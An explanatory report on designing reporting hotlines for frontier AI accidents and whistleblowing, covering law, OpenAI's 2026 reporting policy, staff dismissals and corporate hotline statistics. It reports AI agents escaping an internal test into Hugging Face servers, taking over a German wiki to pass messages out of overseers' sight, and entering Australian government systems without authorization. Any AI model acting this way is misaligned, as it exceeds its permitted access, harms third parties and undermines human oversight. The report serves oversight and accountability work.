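# Designing reporting hotlines for frontier AI accidents that insiders will actually use

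## What a reporting hotline is for at an AI company

A reporting hotline is a standing channel for telling someone in authority about danger or wrongdoing. It may be a telephone number, a web form, an office or a named person. Hospitals, airlines and banks have used such channels for decades. They are newer at companies that train frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), and some of the events to report are new too, such as a model getting out of its test environment or a team skipping a safety test to meet a launch date.

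The people best placed to report such things are insiders, meaning employees, former employees, contractors and outside evaluators with non-public knowledge of a company's AI systems. Much of what they might report is either an AI accident or a near miss. An AI accident is harm, or loss of control over a model, that nobody at the company intended. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not.

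In June 2024, thirteen AI company insiders signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024), asking AI companies to set up a "verifiably anonymous process" for raising concerns about risk. Eleven of them worked or had worked at OpenAI, and two at Google DeepMind. The four who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. That September, MIT Technology Review's *Why We Need an AI Safety Hotline* (2024) described the idea as a hotline. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the legal research group LawAI, has since recommended that any federal bill on AI whistleblowing include a formal reporting process, which could be a hotline or a designated government office.

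### What insiders can see

AI companies use their strongest models themselves, often before anyone else can. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes developers using highly capable models for AI research with little outside oversight. Outsiders lack much of the information it says companies should disclose, including how long the models run without a human steering them, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tested if a model can consistently fool the systems that monitor it. Engineers on the relevant teams know some of this through their ordinary work.

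In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) drew up a similar table two years earlier. It lists the results of safety evaluations, near misses, and cases where a company's procedures failed or staff did not follow them. They also pointed out that the AI Incident Database, a public collection with more than 2,000 reports at the time, covered only tangible harms from AI systems already in use. It would therefore not include a near miss inside a laboratory.

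In the largest publicly known accident of this kind, the AI company's employees had access to evidence that the victim lacked. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an internal cybersecurity test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face detected the attack and published an account on July 16, but could identify the attacker only as an "autonomous AI agent system". According to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, OpenAI employees found clues to the source in internal logs over the following weekend.

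OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that one internal team noticed warning signs in late May, but that their significance was not apparent to the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a monitoring tool raised an alert in late June and that on-call staff decided the test could continue. So a hotline at an AI company is also for getting what one team knows to the people who can stop the run, not only for carrying secrets to the outside world.

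### Accidents and wrongdoing

Hotlines often take in accident reports and whistleblowing reports without distinguishing them. Whistleblowers report what they believe is wrongdoing, while an accident report may describe an event in which nobody did anything wrong. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) separates the two, discussing whistleblower protection as a shield against retaliation for people who report misconduct, and "adverse event reporting" as a way for government and industry to learn from what goes wrong after release.

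The distinction matters because the two kinds of reporter have different fears and needs. An engineer who left a password where a model could find it may well be the only person who knows, and worries about blame. The company needs that engineer's report so it can fix the problem and teach other teams. A whistleblower accuses someone, often someone senior, and needs an investigator whom the accused does not control. A form that begins by asking who broke the rules will discourage the engineer, and a database of lessons run by the safety team won't help a whistleblower whose complaint is about the head of that team.

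The same event can prompt both an accident report and a report of possible wrongdoing. Suppose a model reaches the internet during a test that should have kept it offline. The employee who notices can report this as an accident. If a manager tells the team two weeks later to leave the episode out of the safety assessment, the same employee now has a case of possible wrongdoing to report. People in that position may not know which kind of report they are making, so it seems better to give them one channel for both and leave the classification to triage, the step at which staff sort incoming reports by urgency and credibility before investigating them. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) likewise recommends easy reporting of near misses alongside "protected escalation pathways", and treating near misses as data about the health of the whole system.

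A hotline for individuals is separate from company incident reporting, despite the similar name. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) explains that existing legal duties to report incidents to public authorities fall on those who develop, provide or deploy AI systems. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill before Congress, would likewise require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days, according to *AI models are escaping their cages*, from the office of Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California. But a company can report only what its staff have told it, and it may prefer not to. A hotline for individuals can help with both problems if at least some of its reports go outside the company.

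### Dangers that break no law

In a test case from LawAI, safety testing shows that a model, after a little "jailbreaking" (prompting that gets round its safeguards), gives extremely effective help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The company releases the model anyway, and an employee who worked on the tests tells the government. California's general whistleblower statute protects workers who report a violation of a law or regulation. The release may violate neither, in which case the statute would not protect the employee. Bommasani and colleagues similarly point out that releasing a model without following the company's own published safety policy may be plainly risky but still legal.

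Federal law does not fill the gap. It protects private-sector workers mainly through statutes on particular industries and subjects, such as railroad safety or food safety. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) notes that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public even if no one has broken a law, but it protects only government employees. A few states go further. The same paper names New York, LawAI describes a broad Illinois statute, and California's newer frontier AI law protects warnings about lawful risks if they are catastrophic.

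Trade secret law adds to the problem because nearly everything an AI insider would want to report is confidential. A 2016 federal statute gives immunity to a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so solely to report a suspected violation of law. The employee in LawAI's example suspects no violation, so the statute gives them no immunity. Contracts can also deter reporting. OpenAI's former exit agreements, for example, forbade departing staff to criticize the company if they wanted to keep their vested equity.

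LawAI warns that if the law protected every disclosure about a frontier model, a rival could acquire a company's algorithms by hiring one employee who knew them, and publicity about a dangerous capability could help others reproduce it. These risks are real, but they are also a reason to have a hotline, because lawmakers could limit the broader protection to reports that go to one secure office. The leading federal proposal, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would apply the "substantial and specific danger" standard to AI workers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and it was still pending in August 2026.

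Hotline designers should therefore ask on the form whether something is dangerous, and leave the question of whether it is illegal for later. A company can adopt this rule immediately, but its staff may not believe the promise that goes with it.

### Who receives a report

An insider can report a concern to the company, a regulator, an independent body with relevant expertise, or the press. A hotline is an internal channel if its reports stay within the reporter's company, whether they go to a manager, a safety team or the board, and an external channel if they go to a regulator or another outside body. Some regulators pay the reporter an award, usually a percentage of the penalty the report led to.

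Kolt and colleagues argue that a government recipient of safety information should be able to keep it secure, understand it, act on it with legal authority, and do so independently. The same criteria apply to other recipients, and none is strong on all four. The company understands its own model and can halt a training run at once, but it is judging itself. A regulator has authority but may lack people who can read an evaluation log. Kolt and colleagues described the full combination as a "muscle" that governments still had to grow. An independent body can be expert and impartial but have no power to order anything. Journalists are also independent, but they cannot stop a model, and publication is irreversible.

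Hilton and colleagues accept that employees should first raise concerns through an anonymous process, once an adequate one exists for reaching the board, regulators and an independent organization. Until then, they argue, employees should remain free to go to the public. Companies also benefit from this bargain, because a channel that staff trust is a company's best protection against having its problems reported in the press.

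The signatories asked for anonymity, which is stronger than confidentiality. The recipient of a confidential report knows who sent it and promises not to reveal the name, whereas the recipient of an anonymous report doesn't know the name and so can't reveal it, even under a court order. Anonymity makes follow-up questions harder, unless the system lets both sides exchange messages under a case number. It may also protect the reporter less than it appears to. If four people ran an evaluation, their manager can narrow the possible authors of a detailed report about it to those four at most.

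### How to judge a hotline

Five measures make it possible to compare hotlines across industries. The reporting rate is the number of reports received per 100 employees per year. The capture rate is the share of reportable events that somebody reports. The substantiation rate is the share of investigated reports that prove wholly or partly correct. The other two are retaliation and time to action.

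A hotline can have a low substantiation rate even if none of the senders lied. Besides false reports, which their senders know to be untrue, most hotlines receive honest mistakes and reports that investigators can neither prove nor disprove.

Companies can easily publish their reporting and substantiation rates, but the capture rate matters more, and the other two can badly mislead anyone trying to estimate it. Imagine two AI companies of equal size that have the same number of serious events in a year. Both investigate every report. Each correct report concerns a different serious event, and the other reports concern nothing serious.

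| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Serious events | 40 | 40 |
| Reports received | 60 | 5 |
| Reports found correct | 30 | 4 |
| Reporting rate (per 100 employees) | 6 | 0.5 |
| Substantiation rate | 50% | 80% |
| Capture rate | 75% | 10% |

Firm B looks better on paper. It has a twelfth of the reports, and four in five of them are right. But it has missed 36 serious events and Firm A has missed ten. Under these assumptions the relation is

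capture rate = (reports × substantiation rate) ÷ serious events,

and an outsider who knows the two figures on top still cannot work out the answer without the one below. Had Firm B had only five serious events that year, the same five reports would have meant a capture rate of 80%, and its quiet hotline would have been good news.

Firm B's high substantiation rate may even mean that employees report only when they have proof, leaving ambiguous early warning signs unreported. There are reasons to expect some underreporting at AI companies. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) cites research on groups acting dishonestly when their members share a reward, and a product launch or a rising company valuation is such a reward. Staff may also hesitate to put a danger in writing because a record that the company knew about it could help establish negligence in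 court.

Estimating the number of serious events requires a count that doesn't depend on the hotline, such as a confidential staff survey or a search of a sample of logs. AI companies have an advantage because their models leave extensive records. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI reviewed records of earlier training and found that unauthorized communication between its AI agents had been rising during one training run. Doing such searches routinely and comparing the results with employees' reports would give at least a rough estimate of the hotline's capture rate, the share of serious events that employees report to it.

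Retaliation is harm done to someone at work because they made a report, and that cause can be hard to prove. Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, the researchers said it was for their concern about safety, while the company said it was for how they had handled sensitive information. Counting only proven cases will therefore understate retaliation, and counting allegations may overstate or understate it. Comparing what happens to people who report with what happens to similar colleagues who don't would be more informative, but an anonymous channel makes that comparison hard.

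Time to action is the time between the arrival of a report and the first step that reduces the danger, such as stopping a test or delaying a release. Acknowledging the report or opening a file does not count. In the Hugging Face case, about six weeks passed between the warning signs that one OpenAI team saw in late May and the break-in on July 11, so a hotline that took two months to reach a decision would have been too slow.

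## OpenAI's internal channel, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI has published more about its internal channel than any other frontier AI company. It has also had several public disputes with staff who raised concerns, and in 2026 its models escaped containment more than once. We can therefore compare what the company promised people who report concerns with what happened to warnings in practice, which is rarely possible in this industry.

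### From exit agreements to a written policy

Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements included a clause against criticizing the company. The vested equity at stake (shares or similar rights that staff had already earned) was worth millions of dollars to some people. After press reports about the agreements that month, OpenAI removed the clause from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from it.

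The clause bound people who left, but it also affected current employees who were thinking of reporting a danger. People who report dangers sometimes lose their jobs, and employees who expected that they would then have to stay silent or lose a large part of their savings had a good reason not to report.

Staff also had some reason to doubt the internal route. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in spring 2024, had written a memo about the risk that foreign spies would steal the company's models and methods. He sent it to the board after a major security incident and, by his own account in an interview summarized in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, got an official warning from human resources for doing so. OpenAI has said that the concerns he raised did not lead to his dismissal. But if the warning happened as he describes, colleagues could conclude that they risked discipline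 for taking concerns even to the board.

OpenAI published its internal policy on raising concerns in October 2024, before any other frontier AI company, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, is a nonprofit that advises AI insiders and campaigns for companies to publish such policies. The first version was three pages long. OpenAI extended it to contractors, offered an anonymous two-way message line, and promised to discipline anyone who retaliated.

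AIWI reviewed that version with outside experts, including one who leads work on the international standard for internal whistleblowing systems. They found seven problems that they thought would deter a well-informed insider. The legal team, whose duty is to the company, had too large a role in handling reports. AIWI saw no sign that the board was accountable for the system. OpenAI did not promise people who filed reports any information about the outcome, and staff could not tell which concerns would lead to an independent investigation.

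### Two tracks in the 2026 policy

On January 12, 2026, OpenAI replaced its three-page policy with a thirteen-page version. The new *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) divides reports into misconduct and "AI Safety Concerns". Misconduct is conduct that violates the law or company policy, or endangers health and safety at work. An AI safety concern is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's models or products could harm customers, third parties or society. The policy's examples include gaps in testing before a launch, new risks from a model's capabilities, and failure to follow the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's safety policy for its most capable models.

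Employees can report a safety concern through this channel even if nobody has broken a law. The employee in LawAI's example, who knows that a model gives effective help with biological weapons but can't point to an illegal act, would clearly be entitled to use it. This is a strength, and many corporate policies would not allow such a report.

Staff can take either kind of report to the Compliance team or to the Integrity Line, which Compliance manages. OpenAI says it cannot access the metadata that would identify an anonymous sender, though it can send questions back through the line. It handles the two kinds of report quite differently once they arrive.

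| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred first step | Any of several recipients, including a manager, Compliance, HR, Legal or the Integrity Line | Ordinary work discussions, with Compliance and the Integrity Line as additional channels |
| Acknowledgement | OpenAI aims for 2 business days | No deadline |
| Handling | An investigator gathers documents and interviews people | Compliance reviews the concern with subject experts, in a process "not considered a formal investigation" |
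| Main question | Did someone violate the law or a policy? | Are the right people deciding, with enough information? |
| News for the reporter | An update within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances | Word that the review has ended, with no deadline |
| Later check for retaliation | Possible after 30 to 45 days, for certain types of concern | None stated |

Someone who reports that a model has evaded its monitors therefore has no date by which to expect an answer, unlike someone who reports a padded expense claim. OpenAI says it handles safety concerns separately because judging them takes a lot of context. This seems right, since a compliance officer can't decide alone whether an evaluation was good enough, and competent researchers will often disagree about it. But the need for context doesn't explain why OpenAI could not acknowledge a safety report within two days.

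The safety review is meant to establish whether the appropriate people were informed and involved in a decision. This works well if the people in charge don't know what a junior team knows, because the review should find that they lack the information and pass it up. Compliance can take a concern to senior leadership, to the Safety Advisory Group (an internal group of safety leaders) or to the board's Safety and Security Committee. The review works badly if a fully informed executive has decided to run a risk that the reporter considers reckless. Compliance can then close the matter as a business or policy decision made with the appropriate people involved, without considering whether the decision was a good one.

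The categories of misconduct and safety concern also overlap awkwardly. An intentional violation of an AI safety policy counts as misconduct, while noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework is listed as an example of a safety concern. If a team skips a required test on purpose, the report gets an investigation and a 30-day update, but if the team forgot, it gets a review with no set date. The person reporting usually can't tell which happened and has an incentive to allege intent to get the 30-day update, which is bad for a channel that should also collect honest accounts of accidents.

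The policy strongly encourages staff to use OpenAI's internal channels, but it leaves them free to go to public authorities without telling OpenAI first and protects them from retaliation if they do so in good faith. These authorities include regulators, the police and Congress, and OpenAI gives the California attorney general's hotline as an example of where staff can report potentially catastrophic safety issues. The same policy lists unauthorized disclosure of confidential information to third parties, including the media, as misconduct. Journalists, safety nonprofits and outside evaluators are not public authorities, so an employee needs OpenAI's authorization to give them confidential material. An appendix for the European Union notes that the law there may protect public disclosure in narrow circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public.

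### AIWI's assessment of the new version

AIWI found that OpenAI had at least partly met 8 of the group's 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical. It gave OpenAI credit for the larger role for Compliance, the separate category for AI safety, and the new deadlines. The credit for deadlines is a little generous, since OpenAI sets them only for misconduct. OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun the revision before receiving the group's findings, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from outside criticism.

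AIWI lists several remaining gaps. OpenAI's promise not to retaliate may not be enforceable where no statute backs it, because American employment contracts usually let employers dismiss staff at will. OpenAI does not explain how independent Compliance is from the executives, lawyers and HR staff it may have to investigate. A reporter who disagrees with the outcome has no stated right of appeal or direct route to the board's safety committee. Only the European appendix requires a reporter's consent before anyone shares their identity, and the policy does not commit OpenAI to the monthly updates that California law requires.

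AIWI also points out that the policy contains no performance indicators and no commitment to report the channel's use to the board, employees or the public. Without such figures, outsiders can't work out the reporting rate or the substantiation rate, let alone the capture rate.

AIWI's advice to insiders warns that internal reporting may raise the risk of retaliation. It cites research by Kohn and colleagues showing that people who reported internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That figure doesn't establish a higher risk by itself, because most people who report anything tell someone inside first. Suppose that 95 of 100 reporters start inside the company, five go straight to a regulator, and one in five of each group suffers retaliation. Internal reporters would then make up 19 of the 20 cases, or 95%, although the two routes were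 equally risky. AIWI's advice to see an independent lawyer before escalating anything serious is sound whether or not internal reporting is riskier.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager on the safety team.

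OpenAI said an investigation found that all three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving multiple violations, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. In a public statement on October 9, which Chan quotes, OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. It did not publish the particular violations, which is common in personnel matters. Describing a leak in detail can also make it worse, but without those details outsiders have little to check.

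The three researchers gave different accounts of what OpenAI had told them. Korbak said the company told him orally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that the IT department did not complete her request to remove it when she no longer needed it. Wang also said that she opened an email by accident and reported it within minutes, according to Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*.

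Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. In a joint letter on October 8, the researchers wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing materials. They also denied leaking worries about the monitoring of OpenAI's new Astra model to the press, and said they did not believe their contact with outsiders had gone beyond what their jobs required.

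Both sides agree that OpenAI invited METR in and dismissed the three researchers. They disagree about whether the researchers exceeded their authority and whether that was the real reason for the dismissals. Both could be partly right, since an employee can break an information rule and a company can enforce that rule more strictly against someone who has become inconvenient. The messages, the instructions staff had about METR, and records of how OpenAI treated similar mistakes by other employees would help settle the question. Koch complained on October 12 that the company had repeated its accusation without giving further evidence.

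A better hotline would probably not have prevented the dispute. By both sides' accounts, it concerns contacts and access during ordinary work, not a report to the Integrity Line. Anonymity would not have helped Korbak, whose job was to talk to METR under his own name. The policy's protection for reports to outside authorities doesn't obviously help either, because METR is a private nonprofit.

Some related rules might have helped, though. OpenAI could have set out in writing, before METR arrived, what staff could tell the evaluator and who would decide doubtful cases. It could also treat an evaluator it has invited as a protected recipient of safety concerns, as it already treats a regulator. Someone outside management could review any proposal to dismiss a person who has recently raised a safety concern or worked with such an evaluator. At present, OpenAI treats a complaint of retaliation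 as a misconduct report, which one of its own teams would normally investigate.

Whoever is right about the dismissals, future reporting depends most on what the remaining staff believe. The researchers' letter warned that the abrupt terminations were making their former colleagues afraid to speak. The researchers are not neutral witnesses, since the company had just dismissed them, but such fear would be understandable. The letter went to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). The first two are the bodies to which Compliance can escalate a safety concern. Three people who had already lost their jobs could write to them publicly, but an employee who relies on the policy depends on Compliance to pass the concern on.

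Koch, who helps lead AIWI, and two co-authors pointed out that a few days before the dismissals, OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord in which AI companies committed to working with an independent auditor or evaluator. The commentary was written by campaigners and reads as advocacy. Still, an evaluator learns much of what it knows from employees, and they will tell it less if they can't be sure which conversations are safe.

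### How the agent incidents came to light

The incidents that OpenAI disclosed between July and September 2026 offer some evidence on whether warnings inside the company reach the people who can act. In the Hugging Face case, one team saw warning signs in late May, when agents used an improvised message board and reached the internet without permission. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, responders traced the alert of June 27 to a cybersecurity test whose agents were using an internal server to exchange messages and as a way into the network. The responders therefore knew about the message board too, but they let the test continue.

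The leaders who handled the same server's failure a week later did not know about the message board, and testing resumed on July 7, four days before the break-in. Two groups of employees had known something important that the decision makers did not. OpenAI's safety review should catch this kind of situation if someone files a report.

OpenAI admits weaknesses in how it escalated early warning signs, but doesn't say in its summary of the incident whether anyone on the May team raised a formal concern. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the independent investigators Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe spending a total of six days on OpenAI's premises trying to understand what the models did. Tracing how warnings moved among the staff was not the stated purpose of their visit.

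An employee who filed a report on May 26, when agents first used the server to reach the internet, would have given OpenAI 46 days before the break-in. The safety track has no time limit, but under the 30-day limit for misconduct reports, an update would have been due by June 25, 16 days before the break-in. OpenAI could have sent that update without stopping the test. A report on June 27 would have left only two weeks, so an update could have met the 30-day limit and still come after the break-in.

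OpenAI has since set a much shorter deadline for responding to automated alerts. For the most severe ones, it now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also adding an escalation protocol for misaligned behavior (models acting against their developers' intentions), which is meant to cover problems that either employees or monitoring systems detect. If the protocol sets a similar deadline for engineers' urgent reports, it would close the most serious gap in the January policy.

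Outsiders made another case public. In late August, researchers searching the internet for signs of unauthorized AI activity found that agents had taken over a German wiki in the spring and used it to exchange messages. The site's moderator had been deleting the agents' pages since June. Geo News' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026), a Reuters story, cites two people familiar with the matter as saying OpenAI officials had known for weeks. The day after the story appeared, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behavior, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

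Four people also told Reuters that some OpenAI investigators wanted to look more closely at a wider pattern of agent activity, but met resistance from others in the company, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team discouraged investigation. It also said that the wiki activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face incident and so would not have belonged in the report on it.

Whichever version is correct, unnamed sources with inside knowledge thought an investigation was too narrow, and the public learned of it because they talked to a news agency. They may have complained internally first. But an internal channel is poorly suited to a complaint about how the company is investigating itself, and disclosing confidential information to a reporter is misconduct under the policy. An external channel could have taken the complaint without making it public.

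A hotline would have done much less in the Australian case. On June 18 an OpenAI model got into Australian government systems, including a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found this only in mid-August, while reviewing old training and testing activity after the Hugging Face incident, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). It notified the Australian government on September 10, 84 days after the access, by emailing a public inbox. Unless an employee noticed something in June and kept quiet, nobody could have reported the problem, and only a search of the logs could have found it.

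The delay after mid-August is different, because some employees must have known by then. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It later apologized (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*).

| | Hugging Face | German wiki | Australian systems |
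|---|---|---|---|
| Incident began | July 11 | May | June 18 |
| First known to notice | OpenAI staff saw earlier signs in May; Hugging Face detected the break-in | The site's moderator, by June | OpenAI, in mid-August |
| OpenAI knew of its role | July 20 | Some weeks before September 4 | Mid-August |
| First public account | Hugging Face, July 16 | Outside researchers and Reuters, September 4 | Australia's prime minister, September 23 |
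| Time from start to first public account | 5 days | At least 96 days | 97 days |

OpenAI did not give the first public account in any of the three cases. In the Hugging Face case, it acted quickly once it understood its own role, informing Hugging Face on July 20 and the public a day later. But by then Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was looking for the culprit. With the wiki and the Australian systems, OpenAI waited weeks after learning what had happened. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far would not cover these events, and that voluntary disclosure has its limits.

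### What other companies publish, and whether staff trust it

Other frontier AI companies have published less. When AIWI compared them in January 2026, Anthropic had released a policy on reporting noncompliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. A channel with that scope suits an employee who sees the company break a commitment, but is less clearly suited to reporting a danger the commitments did not anticipate, which OpenAI's broader definition would cover. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their whistleblowing policies.

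AIWI's comparison did not include Microsoft. Like Google and Meta, Microsoft has a public code of conduct that lists where employees can report misconduct, but a general code isn't designed for an engineer who is worried about a model and doesn't suspect anyone of wrongdoing.

AIWI thinks the unpublished systems are unlikely to be stronger than OpenAI's. It may be right, but OpenAI published its policy after an embarrassing public dispute, and one company can publish under pressure while another keeps a better system private. The stronger objection to secrecy is that employees can't get an independent opinion on an unpublished policy, and people considering a job at the company can't read it.

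A policy that is good on paper may still go unused. AIWI assessed the text of OpenAI's policy without surveying employees, so its assessment doesn't show how many of them know the channel exists or would use it. The public evidence comes mostly from people who took their concerns outside the company. They are an unrepresentative group, because an employee whose report led to a quiet fix has no reason to post about it.

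Some people who go public also have complaints that no hotline could resolve. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the two companies on X of racing each other toward superintelligence. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026), and two current Anthropic employees replied in agreement. Coxon was objecting to the whole strategy of both companies, which a compliance team can't change, though it can stop a test or correct a report. The resignation is therefore weak evidence about how well Anthropic handles reports of particular dangers.

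An anonymous staff survey would be more informative. It could ask employees whether they know how to report a danger, whether they would expect to suffer for reporting it, and whether they saw something in the past year that they thought someone should report. Those who answer yes to the last question could say whether anyone did report it, which would give a rough first estimate of the capture rate. Employees would probably answer more honestly if someone other than their employer collected the replies.

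## Corporate ethics hotlines

AI companies publish little about how much their staff use internal channels, so the best guide is the experience of other employers. The largest body of data comes from NAVEX, which sells hotline services and report-management software. Its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports received in 2025 by 4,052 organizations with a total of about 77 million employees.

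### How much staff report, and about what

The median reporting rate was 1.65 reports per 100 employees, the highest NAVEX has recorded, but rates varied widely. A quarter of organizations had rates below 0.71, and a quarter had rates above 4.36. The middle 80% ranged from 0.3 to 13.6. A company with 5,000 employees would get about 83 reports a year at the median rate, but anywhere from 15 to 680 would not be unusual.

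Some of this spread comes from differences in what organizations count. Those that logged only web forms and phone calls had a median of 1.06, while those that also logged emails, letters and conversations with managers had a median of 2.36. An AI company that published its reporting rate would need to say which kinds of reports it counted.

Most reports have nothing to do with physical danger. Workplace conduct (including harassment, discrimination and rudeness) made up 48% of reports, and the broad category of business integrity made up another 35%. Environment, health and safety made up 7%, mostly concerns about the workplace itself. The category that best fits a report about a dangerous AI model is probably "product quality and safety", at 0.69%. That figure slightly understates how often people report dangers to the public, because NAVEX counts complaints about patient care elsewhere.

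At these rates, our company with 5,000 employees would receive a report about product safety about once every two years. An AI company would presumably get more, since its main product is what people worry about, and NAVEX's clients include many retailers and hospitals. But staff who spend nearly all their time on complaints about managers will have little practice judging a report about a model. This is a good reason to give AI safety its own category on the form, as OpenAI has done, and its own expert readers.

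The type of report also affects whether people give their names and whether investigators confirm what they say.

| Type of report | Share of all reports | Anonymous | Substantiation rate | Median days to close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace civility | 7.9% | 43% | 48% | 31 |
| Harassment | 4.6% | 41% | 45% | 30 |
| Discrimination | 5.6% | 40% | 32% | 32 |
| Retaliation | 1.2% | 31% | 16% | 35 |
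| Health and safety | 6.6% | 30% | 64% | 23 |
| Product quality and safety | 0.7% | 18% | 69% | 36 |
| Data privacy | 5.3% | 8% | 74% | 26 |
| Imminent threat | 0.4% | 7% | 83% | 16 |

People who report a hazard or a data leak usually give their names, and they are usually right. People who accuse a colleague of mistreating them are more likely to stay anonymous, and investigators confirm fewer of their reports. One likely reason is that a faulty product or a lost file leaves evidence, while a discrimination case often depends on what a manager was thinking. Reports of AI accidents should mostly resemble the hazard reports, because the company can check them against its logs. A report that an executive concealed the accident would be more like an accusation of mistreatment.

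### Named and anonymous reports

At the median organization, 55% of reports were anonymous, down from 65% in 2009. Across all 2.37 million reports, the share was about 28%, calculated by weighting NAVEX's figure for each type of report by its volume. The overall share is lower because the median counts every organization equally, and the largest ones tend to get a smaller share of anonymous reports.

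The share of reports made anonymously also varies by route, with a median of 71% for web reports, 50% for telephone calls and 3% for other routes, such as email or a conversation with a manager. These other routes brought in 41% of all reports, compared with 34% for web forms and 25% for telephone lines. An AI company that offered only an anonymous web form would miss people who would rather talk to someone they know.

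At the median organization, investigators confirmed 50% of named reports and 34% of anonymous ones. One reason is that anonymous reporters raise more of the complaints that are hard to prove. The true gap in usefulness may be larger, because NAVEX leaves out reports that investigators closed for lack of information, and vague anonymous reports seem especially likely to be closed for that reason.

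Most anonymous reporters never log back in to answer questions. At the median organization, only 31% of anonymous reports had a sender who came back even once, up from 26% in 2024 but below the 2019 peak of 36%. An investigator's question to an anonymous reporter will therefore probably go unread, so the first form has to collect all the essential information. For an AI accident, that would be the model, the time of the run and where to find the logs.

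Discouraging anonymity to get better reports could leave a company with fewer correct ones. Suppose a company receives 100 anonymous reports that investigators can decide, and 34 prove correct. If it stopped accepting anonymous reports, and 50% of the reports made under a name were correct, 68 of the 100 reporters would have to come forward to produce the same 34 correct reports. If more than about a third stayed silent, the company would learn less than before. The 50% assumption is also generous, since giving a name doesn't make a hard case easy to prove.

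### What follows a report

The median organization took 28 days to close a typical case in 2025, a week longer than the year before. In the middle 80% of organizations, the typical case took between 9 and 88 days. A company may stop a dangerous activity on the first day and spend a month establishing what happened, so these figures don't measure how quickly companies act. Between 15% and 25% of cases, depending on the category, closed on the day they arrived, but NAVEX warns that many of these had gone to another department, where they were still open.

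Reporters also took a median of eight days to report an incident. The median was five days for environment, health and safety issues and 15 for accounting problems. Staff at an AI company who notice a model behaving oddly may similarly wait a week to see whether it happens again, and a hotline can't act until they report it.

When investigators confirmed a report, the most common result was discipline, in about a third of cases. Only 7% of confirmed reports led to a change of policy, and 14% led to no action. At organizations with fewer than 2,500 employees, 36% led to no action. This pattern suits complaints about individual misconduct but would be a poor result for accident reports, because engineers who see that discipline is the most common result will be slow to report themselves.

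About 28,000 of the reports were complaints of retaliation, or 1.2% of the total, up from just under 1% in 2022. Investigators confirmed 16% of the retaliation complaints they decided, which is at most about 4,500 cases among 77 million employees. We can learn very little from these numbers about how many people suffered for reporting, because an employee punished for using a hotline has little reason to use it again. NAVEX cautions that a low number of retaliation complaints doesn't necessarily mean a low risk of retaliation.

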